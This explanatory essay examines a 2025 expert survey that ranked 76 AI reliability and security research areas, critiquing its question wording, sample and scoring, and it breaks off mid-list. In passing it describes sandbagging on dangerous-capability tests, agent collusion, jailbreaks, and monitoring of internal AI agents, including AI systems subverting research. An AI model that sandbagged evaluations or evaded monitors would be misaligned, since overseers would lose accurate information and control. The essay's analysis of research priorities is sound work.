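# The 2025 expert survey ranking AI reliability and security research areas

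## What was the survey, and why was it done?

Research on AI reliability and security is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended and protect them against theft, tampering and misuse. It includes dozens of lines of work, from testing for dangerous abilities to physically protecting data centres, and funders have to choose among them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas, then ranked the 76 areas that received enough ratings.

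The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the report on 27 May 2025. Three of the eight authors worked there: Joe O'Brien, Jam Kraprayoon and Cara Labrador. Jeremy Dolan, who co-led the report with O'Brien, and Jonah Dykhuizen were independent researchers. Jay Kim was at Williams College, Jeba Sania at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Sebastian Becker at Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs donations to charities. Specialists answered the online questionnaire between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025.

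On the questionnaire's opening page, the authors told respondents that the results would guide funders, from philanthropic organisations to government agencies. The finished report also addresses policymakers and ends with recommendations to them. Besides the ranking, the authors published the full list of research areas with a short description of each, the questionnaire, and a table of the average scores, so readers can check many of the report's claims against the numbers.

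### What the research covers

The authors limited the list to technical work on an AI model or its immediate surroundings, including the hardware it runs on and the systems that control access to it. They left out law, policy and the study of AI's social effects. They focused mainly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text.

A laboratory might run a dangerous-capability evaluation to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it underperformed on the test and would do better after release. Researchers call the second case sandbagging. A developer might cause it deliberately, because it is easier to get regulators to accept a model that looks harmless. Finding abilities that a test has missed is an evaluation problem.

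LLM agents are language models that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by writing code and running it, without a person approving each step. This creates an oversight problem, because if something goes wrong partway through, people may notice only after the damage is done. Researchers working on this problem build automated tools that track what the agent does.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A model's internal numbers can contain information that is missing from its answers. In one research area, "eliciting latent knowledge", researchers try to extract that information so that people don't have to rely on the answers alone.

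The security example is closer to ordinary computer security. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Researchers look for ways to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and for hardware that protects them even from a thief with physical access to the machine.

The rest of the list is more varied than the title suggests. It includes areas on fairness, privacy and ethics, robots, the mathematics of why neural networks learn at all, and whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain's workings in a computer. The authors sorted the 105 areas into 20 categories of three to seven areas each. Respondents picked the categories closest to their expertise and rated only the areas in those categories.

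The project went by three names. Respondents filled in an "AI Assurance and Reliability Research Priorities Survey". The *Expert Survey* abstract on the 2025 website of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has "AI Safety & Security" in its title, and the published report has "AI Reliability & Security". None of these documents explains the changes, and some of the older wording remains. IAPS's web summary, *Expert Survey*, has "reliability" in its title but still uses the phrase "safety and security research directions" in its claim to be first. The three versions give the same numbers of respondents and research areas, so they describe the same survey.

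Respondents rated the *importance* and *tractability* of research areas on a 1 to 5 scale of agreement. *Importance* is how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. *Tractability* is how strongly they agreed that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The authors chose that amount and period to match decisions that funders face in the near term. An area's *promise score* is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so the highest possible score is 25.

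### Why the authors wanted a ranking

O'Brien and colleagues say three things hold back AI reliability and security research: funding has grown but is still too small for the problem, too few researchers have the necessary skills, and nobody is sure which research directions reduce the most risk for a given effort. Their survey aims to address only the third.

The paper lists these bottlenecks without figures, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes to the problem. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle to progress. This is a small hint that, at least for those five, uncertainty about where to spend was not the main problem.

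The authors fear that without a ranking, funders, policymakers and newcomers to the field will put their money and attention into the most visible laboratories and the currently dominant kinds of research, leaving too little for less publicised work that would do more good. They cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who described in 1968 how scientists who are already famous collect a disproportionate share of the credit. This concern seems plausible, but it is less clear that polling specialists addresses it. The authors recruited respondents mainly by inviting people who had written the papers they listed as examples of each area. These people know the existing lines of research well, but they also built them, and few people have written papers on neglected ideas, so few could be invited this way.

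Three overviews describe the field's open problems, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none explicitly ranks research directions, so a funder could read them and still not know which to fund first. One is Anwar and colleagues' *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which O'Brien and colleagues drew on heavily for their initial list. The other two, both from 2025, are the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

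Earlier surveys of experts covered other questions. Schuett and colleagues asked about governance practices in 2023. Other surveys measured attitudes to AI safety as a whole. For example, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers how much AI safety should be prioritised relative to the present, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". In a similar survey from 2016, 47% of respondents wanted it to have more priority. Such a figure may help to persuade someone that safety deserves money, but it doesn't help people who already agree to decide between interpretability and data-centre security.

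### Was it the first?

O'Brien and colleagues describe their study as the first to quantify expert judgement across a comprehensive set of technical topics in this field and to rank the topics by promise. People had scored research areas before. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave each of ten areas a score out of ten for how much it helps prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Interpretability and accountability got 8, while preference learning (working out what a person wants) got 1. He also scored each area for its educational value and for how neglected it was in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. The scores are one person's opinion, and Critch calls them "entirely subjective", though he gives reasons for them. He scored accountability highly, but in the 2025 survey none of the four accountability areas received enough ratings to be ranked.

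*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, came closer to the later survey's method. Its appendix has a table on importance, tractability and neglectedness, as Hendrycks pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter. In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks rated a somewhat longer list on the same three criteria, using dots as scores. For example, building AI systems that can do moral philosophy got three dots for importance, three for neglectedness (nobody was working on it) and one for tractability.

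These are again the authors' own ratings, so they do not contradict the claim to be the first *survey* of this kind. They do show a gap in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who did not ask the 53 respondents how neglected each area was, although the worry about overlooked work was a large part of the case for the survey. The tractability question partly captures neglectedness, because it is about what *additional* money would achieve. But a respondent could think that an area already has plenty of funding and still give it a 5, because they expect another $10 million to produce measurable advances.

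A survey by AE Studio, a technology company, is harder to reconcile with the claim. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. They were recruited almost entirely through a post on the web forum LessWrong. The researchers rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising technical directions, followed by hands-on methods for current systems, such as eliminating deception or adjusting a model by further training. Proposals to have AI systems do the alignment work themselves came next, and theoretical approaches, such as designs that come with a proof of safety, came last.

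Specialists had compared technical research directions in a published survey a year before the IAPS report, and more than twice as many took part as in the IAPS survey. O'Brien and colleagues do not mention it when they discuss earlier surveys, and their statement that the few existing ones dealt with governance practices or general attitudes is too strong. The 2025 survey was new mostly in its level of detail. Berg and colleagues asked a single question about promise, using broad families of research. O'Brien and colleagues asked separately about importance and tractability, for much narrower areas, and tied the answers to a stated amount of harm and a stated sum of money.

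The word "comprehensive" in the claim also needs qualifying. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that their list did not cover the whole field, and respondents suggested 16 further research directions in their written comments.

Other studies have asked related but different questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 about which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk. It gives opinions and reasons but no scores. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander kept 50 responses from readers with experience in AI alignment. They compared the value of things a grant might buy, such as one more AI journalist, with the value of one more technical alignment researcher. This also produced a ranking for funders, but it treated technical research as a single category. *Prioritization of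 Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted 272 experts on which *risks* deserve priority. But the severity of a risk does not show which research would reduce it, or whether $10 million would be enough to make progress.

Because the two surveys overlap, the IAPS results can also be compared with AE Studio's. In both, evaluations did well and theory did badly. Interpretability shared the top place in the 2024 AE Studio survey, but its seven areas in the 2025 IAPS survey ranked anywhere from 13th to 60th. Some of this difference may come from the finer IAPS list, which let respondents favour one kind of interpretability and doubt another. The agreement on evaluations should not be given too much weight, because the two groups of respondents may share members and probably share habits of thought. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers prefer evaluations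 and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and good for their standing, and warned that the field might be settling for what is easy to advance. They had a stake in saying so, since AE Studio favours neglected approaches and expected its own work to land in the unpopular theoretical group. But their suspicion is directly relevant to the IAPS survey, which defines tractability as *measurable* advances within two years.

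### The main findings

Work on forecasting, testing for and monitoring dangerous capabilities received most of the highest promise scores. The top-ranked area was how new abilities emerge as models grow, but only three respondents rated its importance and only four rated its tractability. Mathematical theory of how neural networks learn ranked last. Several security problems, such as controlling access to a model's weights, scored high on importance but low on tractability. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one research area 4 or more for both importance and tractability.

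## What exactly were the experts asked to rate?

The first draft of the list drew heavily on *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda that O'Brien and colleagues chose for its structured overview of problems specific to LLMs. It describes 18 obstacles to making language models safe and lists more than 200 research questions, each roughly big enough for a dissertation. An overview by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues and a market report on AI assurance technology also influenced how O'Brien and colleagues organised the list.

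The survey follows the agenda very closely in places. Anwar and colleagues discuss agents under five headings: agents that keep learning, instructions that leave the goal vague, the side effects of pursuing goals, the difficulty of monitoring, and the risks of giving agents tools. The survey's category on agents covers the same five topics in four research areas. Three of the survey's five areas on values keep the agenda's headings almost word for word.

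Anwar and colleagues had already given priority to problems that were not speculative and that applied to current and forthcoming models, so a list built on their agenda starts out weighted toward such problems. But the list also includes hardware security, the mathematics of deep learning and whole-brain emulation, which have no counterpart among the agenda's 18 challenges.

Over about three weeks in late October and November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues discussed the draft individually with roughly 15 specialists, who suggested items to add, remove or reword. The authors then decided which suggestions to take, balancing full coverage against a manageable questionnaire. They concede that these decisions were subjective and may have biased the selection. They don't say which items changed at this stage, so outsiders can't check the decisions. Usman Anwar, Peter Hase and David Krueger, whom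 they thank for feedback on the project, all co-wrote the original agenda, so the advice was not entirely independent of the draft's main source.

In December 2024 the authors tested the questionnaire on a small group, again one to one, and then clarified the rating scales, area descriptions and introductory text.

### What the authors left out

The authors limited the list to technical work on or around a model, so they dropped the agenda's chapters on governance and on how AI affects jobs, inequality, education and economic development. They also left out other sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. They did this to examine a single kind of intervention in more detail, and they hoped later surveys would cover the rest.

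The survey didn't apply its technical rule strictly, since two of the areas include things that don't look much like technical work on a model. "Methods for mitigating power concentration in AI" includes decentralised governance and a fairer allocation of resources, and another area includes wider participation in governing AI systems.

The authors also didn't require an area to relate to severe harm. The list therefore includes topics such as cultural sensitivity, where mass casualties are not the usual concern, and respondents had to judge even these by whether they would prevent mass casualties or huge economic losses.

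Other lists of research priorities cover more than the 2025 survey did. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on making society more resilient, for example by helping economic and security institutions adapt to AI. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues put policy and technical projects on the same list and asked 14 workshop participants to score their importance. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets came first, and systems for sharing information about threats and incidents came second. Neither was an option in the 2025 survey. Fourteen people are too few to establish that policy work matters more, but a funder can't use the 2025 ranking to choose between policy and technical work.

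### The 20 categories

The table gives the number of research areas in each category and describes one of them.

| Category | Areas | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical foundations and provable safety | 6 | Proving mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement |
| Training and fine-tuning for alignment and safety | 7 | Checking and filtering training data |
| Scalable oversight and alignment techniques | 5 | Having models criticise each other's arguments before a human judge |
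| In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 7 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow |
| Interpretability, explainability and transparency | 7 | Eliciting latent knowledge |
| Robustness | 5 | Blocking prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards |
| Science of AI evaluation | 5 | Finding abilities that earlier tests missed |
| Domain-specific evaluations | 4 | Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks |
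| Agentic LLMs and single-agent risks | 4 | Monitoring what an LLM agent does |
| Multi-agent interactions | 6 | Detecting collusion between agents |
| Cooperative AI and mechanism design | 3 | Helping people and AI systems work together |
| Fairness | 6 | Measuring and reducing bias |
| Accountability | 4 | Tracing a text to the model that wrote it |
| Ethics | 5 | Adapting models to different cultures |
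| Choosing and operationalising values | 5 | Managing conflicts between values |
| Privacy | 5 | Studying how harmless data can reveal secrets |
| Cybersecurity for AI models | 6 | Encrypting a model's weights |
| Hardware and infrastructure security | 7 | Protecting data centres |
| General understanding of deep learning | 4 | Double descent and overparameterization |
| Safety in systems other than LLMs | 4 | Making robots safe around people |

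The areas differ greatly in size. "Evaluation methodology and metrics" covers how to design better measures for AI systems in general, how to allow for scaffolding (extra software that helps a model perform a task), and how to describe the trade-off between safety and performance. That trade-off alone is one of the 18 foundational challenges in the agenda by Anwar and colleagues, where it has four subsections.

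"Double descent and overparameterization" is mostly about why a model's errors on new data can fall as the model gets larger, then rise around the point where it can just fit its training data exactly, then fall again. Researchers also want to understand why a model with far more adjustable numbers than it seems to need can still do well on new data.

Respondents rated both areas with the same two statements. A wide area has an advantage on importance because solving all its problems would achieve much more. It may also have an advantage on tractability, because a respondent only needs to think of one part where money would help. A funder who likes a wide area's score still has to work out which part to fund.

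Some areas also overlap. The descriptions of weight security, confidential computing and data-centre security all mention secure enclaves, or trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a computer that keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Weight security is in a different category from the other two. Defences against poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to corrupt the model, also appear in two categories. Respondents rated only the categories they chose, so different groups could have rated much the same work under different names.

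### What a respondent saw

The questionnaire opened with a page on its purpose, the definition of severe harm, and a warning that the list was "neither exhaustive nor perfect". Respondents then chose their categories. The authors estimated that each category would take ten minutes and told respondents that completing even one would be extremely valuable.

For each chosen category, respondents saw a short description and the names of its areas. For each area in turn, they then read a description and rated two statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could answer "don't know" instead of choosing the neutral middle option if they lacked the knowledge to judge an area. The authors encouraged them to skip unfamiliar areas and randomised the order of items so that no area would benefit from its position.

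Respondents could use a text box below the two statements to suggest how to measure progress in the area and to add other comments. Each category ended with three more open questions, about the most important challenge, any missing areas and the main obstacles to progress.

Ten minutes for a category with seven areas leaves less than a minute and a half per area to read the description, give two ratings and write a comment. The published list cites example papers for each area, but respondents didn't see them, so two people could have had different research in mind when they rated the same area, particularly a broad one.

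### The importance statement

To rate importance, respondents read a statement that begins "Resolving the core challenges of this sub-area and implementing the resulting solutions" and decided whether this "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. They were supposed to assume that the research succeeds and that people use the results, so doubts about whether anyone can solve the problem, or whether companies would pay for the solution, should not lower the score.

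O'Brien and colleagues wanted a threshold for severe harm that was concrete and easy for experts from different backgrounds to understand. They compare it to nuclear safety, where the US regulator uses numerical targets for the risk of death. Lawmakers have since set a lower threshold for AI than the survey's 100 deaths or $10 billion. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, this harm must come from a single incident.

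The survey's statement has no such condition. One respondent could have counted many small losses, such as unfairly refused loans, that add up to $10 billion over the years, while another thought only of sudden disasters. This could greatly affect the scores of areas such as fairness and privacy.

The ratings also don't reflect how far a harm exceeds the threshold, so research that would prevent an accident with 101 deaths and research that would prevent human extinction can both get a 5. The scale measures how strongly a respondent agrees, so a 5 may mean great confidence in a moderate benefit. Someone who sees a small chance of an enormous benefit has no obvious answer. "Significantly" is ambiguous too, because halving a tiny risk is a large relative reduction but a small absolute one.

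### The tractability statement

To rate an area's tractability, respondents considered "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years", all of it going to that area. They rated whether the investment would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges. They didn't have to assume a complete solution for this rating.

This wording puts slow and expensive research at a disadvantage. If a line of research needs five years to show a result, a respondent should disagree with the statement even if they expect the research to succeed. Ten million dollars pays for a lot of mathematics, but much less work on designing specialised chips that compute on encrypted data, which is another of the 105 areas.

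The authors acknowledge both effects. They say they fixed the sum and period to give funders usable answers about what a modest extra contribution could do, rather than about a "grand-challenge" bet. For funders who can spend more or wait longer, they separately list the areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance on this budget.

This is a reasonable defence. Without a stated budget, one respondent might imagine a single research grant and another a national programme, so their ratings wouldn't be comparable. But because the survey specified $10 million and two years, a low tractability score could mean either that an area is hopeless or that it needs $50 million.

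Gekker and colleagues did not use a fixed budget. In interviews of about an hour, seven additional experts used a scoring guide to estimate the effort each project would take, including organisational difficulty as well as money. Researchers separately counted the existing efforts on each project, and the team combined these figures with the importance scores into a measure of cost-effectiveness. This measure accounts for how neglected each project is, which the 2025 survey captured only indirectly, but it doesn't show funders how much money a project would need.

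Expensive technical work also did worse under that method. Confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights were among the ten most important projects, but not among the ten most cost-effective. An online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness. So the $10 million wording is probably not the only reason large engineering projects do poorly in such exercises. They cost a lot, and they will rank lower under any method that counts effort.

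A more basic difficulty is that the two statements in the 2025 survey refer to different amounts of progress. The importance statement is about a complete solution in use, while the tractability statement is about an advance within two years. Respondents did not estimate how much risk the $10 million would remove. This may not matter much for some work, since each new test for a dangerous ability can be useful on its own. But half-finished defences for a model's weights may achieve little, because a thief needs only one way in. Such an area could get high ratings on both statements even if the first $10 million achieved almost nothing.

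### The areas that respondents missed

O'Brien and colleagues want respondents to be able to add research areas in future versions of the survey. They don't name the 16 directions that respondents proposed this time, so it isn't clear whether these were large omissions or narrower versions of areas already on the list. The count could also be too low, because respondents answered the question about missing areas only for the categories they had chosen.

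Nobody rated the 16 proposals, so none of them could enter the ranking. By contrast, participants at the workshop run by Gekker and colleagues proposed additions to the initial list of 60 projects before they scored anything, so new ideas had the same chance as old ones. The 2025 survey also mentions newer problems that its list predates, such as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improve when they get more computing power to do so.

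## Who answered, and how were they chosen?

O'Brien and colleagues started with the example papers for each research area. They invited the first authors and some co-authors, if they had relevant expertise and enough experience. They found more people by searching the literature of particular fields, and by asking specialists who the leading people were in small or new fields.

The survey team sent 470 invitations on 21 December 2024 and three reminders in January. The team then counted the answers for each area and invited 45 more people on 22 February 2025 to get more answers in the categories with the fewest. These people had ten days before the survey closed on 4 March, and got one reminder, on 3 March.

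Fifty-three people rated at least one area, fewer than the authors had aimed for. They are considering a payment or some other incentive for future versions.

### Two figures that need correcting

The paper gives the response rate as 10.6%, but 53 responses to 515 invitations is 10.3%. The printed figure would be right for 500 invitations, so perhaps 15 never arrived. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter.

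The researchers call their 10.3% response rate "roughly comparable" to the 15% that Grace and colleagues got in a 2024 survey of AI researchers. At 15%, about 77 people would have answered instead of 53. The true rate may be below 10.3%, because the researchers think some people may have forwarded the survey to specialists who were not on the invitation list. Respondents were anonymous unless they chose to leave a name, so nobody can tell how many of the 53 received the survey that way.

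The bigger worry with a response rate this low is that the people who answered may differ from the roughly 460 who didn't. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause severe harm, as the opening page defined it, may have closed the questionnaire at that page. This is only a guess, because the authors have no information about the people who didn't answer.

The average respondent rated about ten areas, or roughly two categories' worth. The paper reports that 53 people assessed one or more areas and made 546 assessments in total, which is 10.3 per person. It also gives "mean: 5.2, SD: 3.57" in brackets. This mean is the number of ratings per area (546 divided by 105), but it is easy to misread as the number per person because it comes right after the number of respondents. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts spread around their mean, also fits the per-area reading.

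### The respondents

The survey also included four optional questions about field, position, years of experience and type of employer, which 43 of the 53 respondents answered. About half of the 43 were academics, counting doctoral students at least a year into their programme. Most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits, and only one worked mainly for a government.

The respondents' fields varied much less than their employers. Of the 43 who answered, 36 (84%) gave machine learning, AI or computer science as their main area of expertise, three (7%) gave public policy or governance, and the other four were spread across the social sciences, philosophy and all other fields. Even if all ten people who skipped these questions came from outside computing, computing specialists would still make up about two-thirds of the sample.

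Respondents most often had five to ten years of experience, followed by three to five. The smallest group had less than three years. The survey had no question about which country people worked in, so it is impossible to say whether the answers mostly reflect American and British research.

In their conference abstract, O'Brien and colleagues describe the sample as "53 diverse experts". That description fits the range of their employers. A technical sample makes sense for a survey of technical research, but it is a weaker basis for judging the areas on fairness, ethics and values, where some of the relevant expertise is in law, philosophy and the social sciences.

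### How free choice produced uneven coverage

Respondents picked their own categories, which spared a specialist in chip security from having to guess about machine ethics. But the authors set no minimum or maximum number of people per category, so respondents unknowingly decided which areas received a score.

Respondents mostly decided which areas to rate on the page where they chose categories. Those who picked a category usually rated nearly every area in it, so areas within a category have similar numbers of ratings. For instance, each of the seven areas in hardware and infrastructure security has seven importance ratings. The table groups the categories by the number of importance ratings per area.

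| Importance ratings per area | Categories |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | Science of AI evaluation |
| 9 to 12 | Theoretical foundations and provable safety; scalable oversight |
| 5 to 9 | Interpretability; hardware and infrastructure security; agentic LLMs; multi-agent interactions |
| 3 to 5 | Training and fine-tuning; robustness; cybersecurity for AI models; values; cooperative AI; general understanding of deep learning; three of the four domain-specific evaluation areas; three of the seven areas on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling |
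| Too few ratings to rank | Fairness; accountability; ethics; privacy; safety in systems other than LLMs; the other five areas from the two divided categories |

The 11 areas in two categories, evaluation science and theoretical foundations, account for about a quarter of the 546 assessments. But 29 of the 76 ranked areas have only three or four importance ratings, so their exact positions could easily change.

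O'Brien and colleagues say they spread their invitations roughly evenly across the categories, so the imbalance arose mainly from who replied and what they chose. They suggest that the many machine-learning academics may have favoured topics popular in their field over privacy or fairness. They also mention network bias, meaning that people in the same professional circles may have been more likely to take part.

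Network bias seems to explain the pattern better than popularity within machine learning does, though the numbers are small enough that chance may also have played a part. Only four people rated defences against jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, although this is a large and active field. Eleven rated embedded agency, a much more specialised topic about how an agent can reason about itself as part of the world it acts in. Nine rated iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step. These last two ideas come from a fairly small community that has worried about highly capable AI for years.

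The second round of invitations was unlikely to fix this. At the overall response rate, 45 invitations would bring in about five people. If each picked two categories, they would make ten choices in total, spread across all the categories the authors were trying to fill. Bringing five nearly empty categories up to three respondents each could take as many as 15 choices. The authors don't say which categories they targeted or how many of the 45 replied.

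### The 29 areas without a rank

The authors left an area out of the ranking if two or fewer people had rated its importance, or if two or fewer had rated its tractability. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, 24 of them because a whole category fell below the line:

- all six areas of fairness
- all four areas of accountability, including auditing tools
- all five areas of ethics
- all five areas of privacy
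- all four areas of safety in systems other than LLMs
- four of the seven areas on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling: two on how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, one on the theory of scaling, and one on how scale and training affect reasoning
- automated AI R&D evaluations, which test whether a model can do AI research and development itself

The 76 ranked areas received 505 importance ratings in total, which leaves about 40 assessments for these 29 areas, or between one and two each. The scores for these 29 are unpublished.

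The categories missing from the ranking may simply have lacked volunteers, so a funder can't infer from their absence that experts thought least of them. Three people rated the area in 76th place and on average disagreed with both statements about it, which is at least slight evidence against it. Fairness has no published result, favorable or unfavorable.

The paper blurs this distinction in one place, where it says that all the areas on multi-agent interactions came in the top 30 "out of 105 total" and that only the domain-specific evaluations matched this. The paper ranks only 76 areas, and one of the four domain-specific evaluation areas has no rank.

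Some of what went missing is also not obvious from the category names. "Mitigating harmful outputs" was one of the five ethics areas, and its description covers filtering, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training guided by people's judgements of a model's answers). AI companies use these methods routinely. A specialist in them could easily have chosen the training or robustness category, and so never seen the area that described their work.

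### The cost of a gap: automated AI research

The missing area on automated AI R&D is the clearest example of how much can depend on one or two people. Its description covers tests of whether a model can generate research ideas, propose better algorithms or advance AI capabilities on its own. The other three areas in the category all finished in the top five. They cover tests for cyberattack skills, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for deception and related abilities.

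At least four people chose this category, because four rated the cyberattack tests. At least two of those four must have left one or both statements about automated research unrated. The weapons tests, which ranked second, had only three ratings on each statement and would also have dropped out of the ranking if one more person had skipped them.

By 2026 the missing subject, the automation of AI R&D, had become one of the central questions about AI development. If AI systems do a growing share of the work that produces their successors, progress could speed up while people understand less of it. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmark tests, is not enough to measure or forecast this automation. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

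Two months later, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics to fill the gap. They argue that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. It is also unclear how much a good score translates into faster work inside a real company. There is very little data on the consequences, such as how often an AI system's mistakes get past human reviewers.

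Chan and colleagues are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, or because researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs and people accept constant monitoring of software but would not accept it for themselves. To find out which effect is stronger, companies would have to track metrics such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often an AI system subverts the research process.

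Only two of the 14 metrics, test scores and controlled trials that compare AI with human researchers, measure what AI systems can do. The area on the 2025 list was about designing tests of this kind, so even a full set of ratings would have covered only part of what people now want to measure.

Developers have started to publish their own figures. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the company's internal data to examine how far its model Claude gets with increasingly open-ended work. Anthropic found that large gaps remained when Claude had to use judgement to choose goals, in both engineering and research. The company says these gaps separate today's AI from a system that could design its own successor.

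In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed, runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement).

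Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 (AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic also released figures relevant to the oversight gap. As Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. People therefore check very little of the work directly, and the figures don't measure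 how many problems the monitors miss.

All of this is Anthropic's account of itself, and Claude rated its own share of the work, so the index needs an outside check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several other organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own staff's.

It is also unclear what anyone should do with the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no one has said which value of these metrics would mean the risk is too high. This objection applies to Anthropic's index as well. Its 26% is a striking number, but nothing in the index shows whether 40% would be a reason to stop. The paper also criticises the metrics of Chan and colleagues as lagging, meaning they would reveal a change only after it had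 happened. This is too sweeping, since Chan and colleagues present capability tests as *leading* indicators of what AI could soon automate.

None of this proves that the area would have scored well in early 2025. Respondents might have agreed that it was important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. That sum could pay for better tests, and for the staff surveys and time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues want outside organisations to develop. It would not give outside researchers access to a company's internal records unless the company agreed to share them.

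## How were the ratings turned into a ranking?

O'Brien and colleagues coded the five answer options from 1 to 5. For each of the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each statement, they multiplied mean importance by mean tractability to get the promise score, then ranked the areas by that score.

The area on overseeing and monitoring LLM agents shows how this works. It received nine ratings on each statement. The importance ratings add up to 42 and the tractability ratings to 38, so the means are 4.67 and 4.22:

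(42 ÷ 9) × (38 ÷ 9) = 19.70

This puts the area in fourth place. Multiplying the rounded means gives 19.71 instead, because the authors rounded only at the end.

For this area the authors also published the variances, 0.50 for importance and 0.44 for tractability. Only one set of nine ratings fits each pair of mean and variance, so readers can work out how many people gave each answer:

| Answer | Importance | Tractability |
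|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongly agree) | 7 | 3 |
| 4 (agree) | 1 | 5 |
| 3 (neutral) | 1 | 1 |

Nobody who rated the area disagreed with either statement.

Some respondents rated an area on only one of the two statements, so an area's two mean ratings can come from slightly different groups of respondents, as they do for the top-ranked area.

### Why the authors multiplied

The authors multiplied the mean ratings for importance and tractability because they think an area must do well on both to deserve priority. Adding the means would not reward balance. For example, uncertainty quantification (working out how much confidence to place in a model's predictions) has a mean of 3.75 on both statements, while access control (restricting who can reach a model's weights and how) has 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Both pairs add up to 7.50, but their products are 14.06 and 13.06, so uncertainty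 quantification ranks 35th and access control 44th.

Multiplying the two means penalizes imbalance only mildly. The area on how LLMs reason internally has the highest possible importance, 5.00, but a tractability of only 3.50. Its score of 17.50 equals that of research on checking whether interpretability methods work, which has about 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability. If an area must do well on both, it would make more sense to compare the lower of each area's two means, and the research on checking interpretability methods would then rank higher.

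Another option is to publish more than one ranking. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, with one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. Irregular notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. A funder able to take on a hard but important project can find it at the top of the importance list, whereas a low tractability rating pushes it down the promise ranking. O'Brien and colleagues partly make up for this by printing both mean ratings next to each score.

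### What a promise score doesn't measure

O'Brien and colleagues say they designed their definitions to assess how much severe harm a realistic amount of funding could be expected to prevent. The promise score does not measure this, because importance refers to a complete solution and tractability only to measurable progress. To connect the two, a funder would need to know what share of the problem $10 million would solve.

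In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the missing share is part of the calculation. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers with a large social impact, and its framework multiplies three quantities:

- scale: how much good it would do to solve the problem
- solvability: what fraction of the problem people would solve if they doubled the resources going to it
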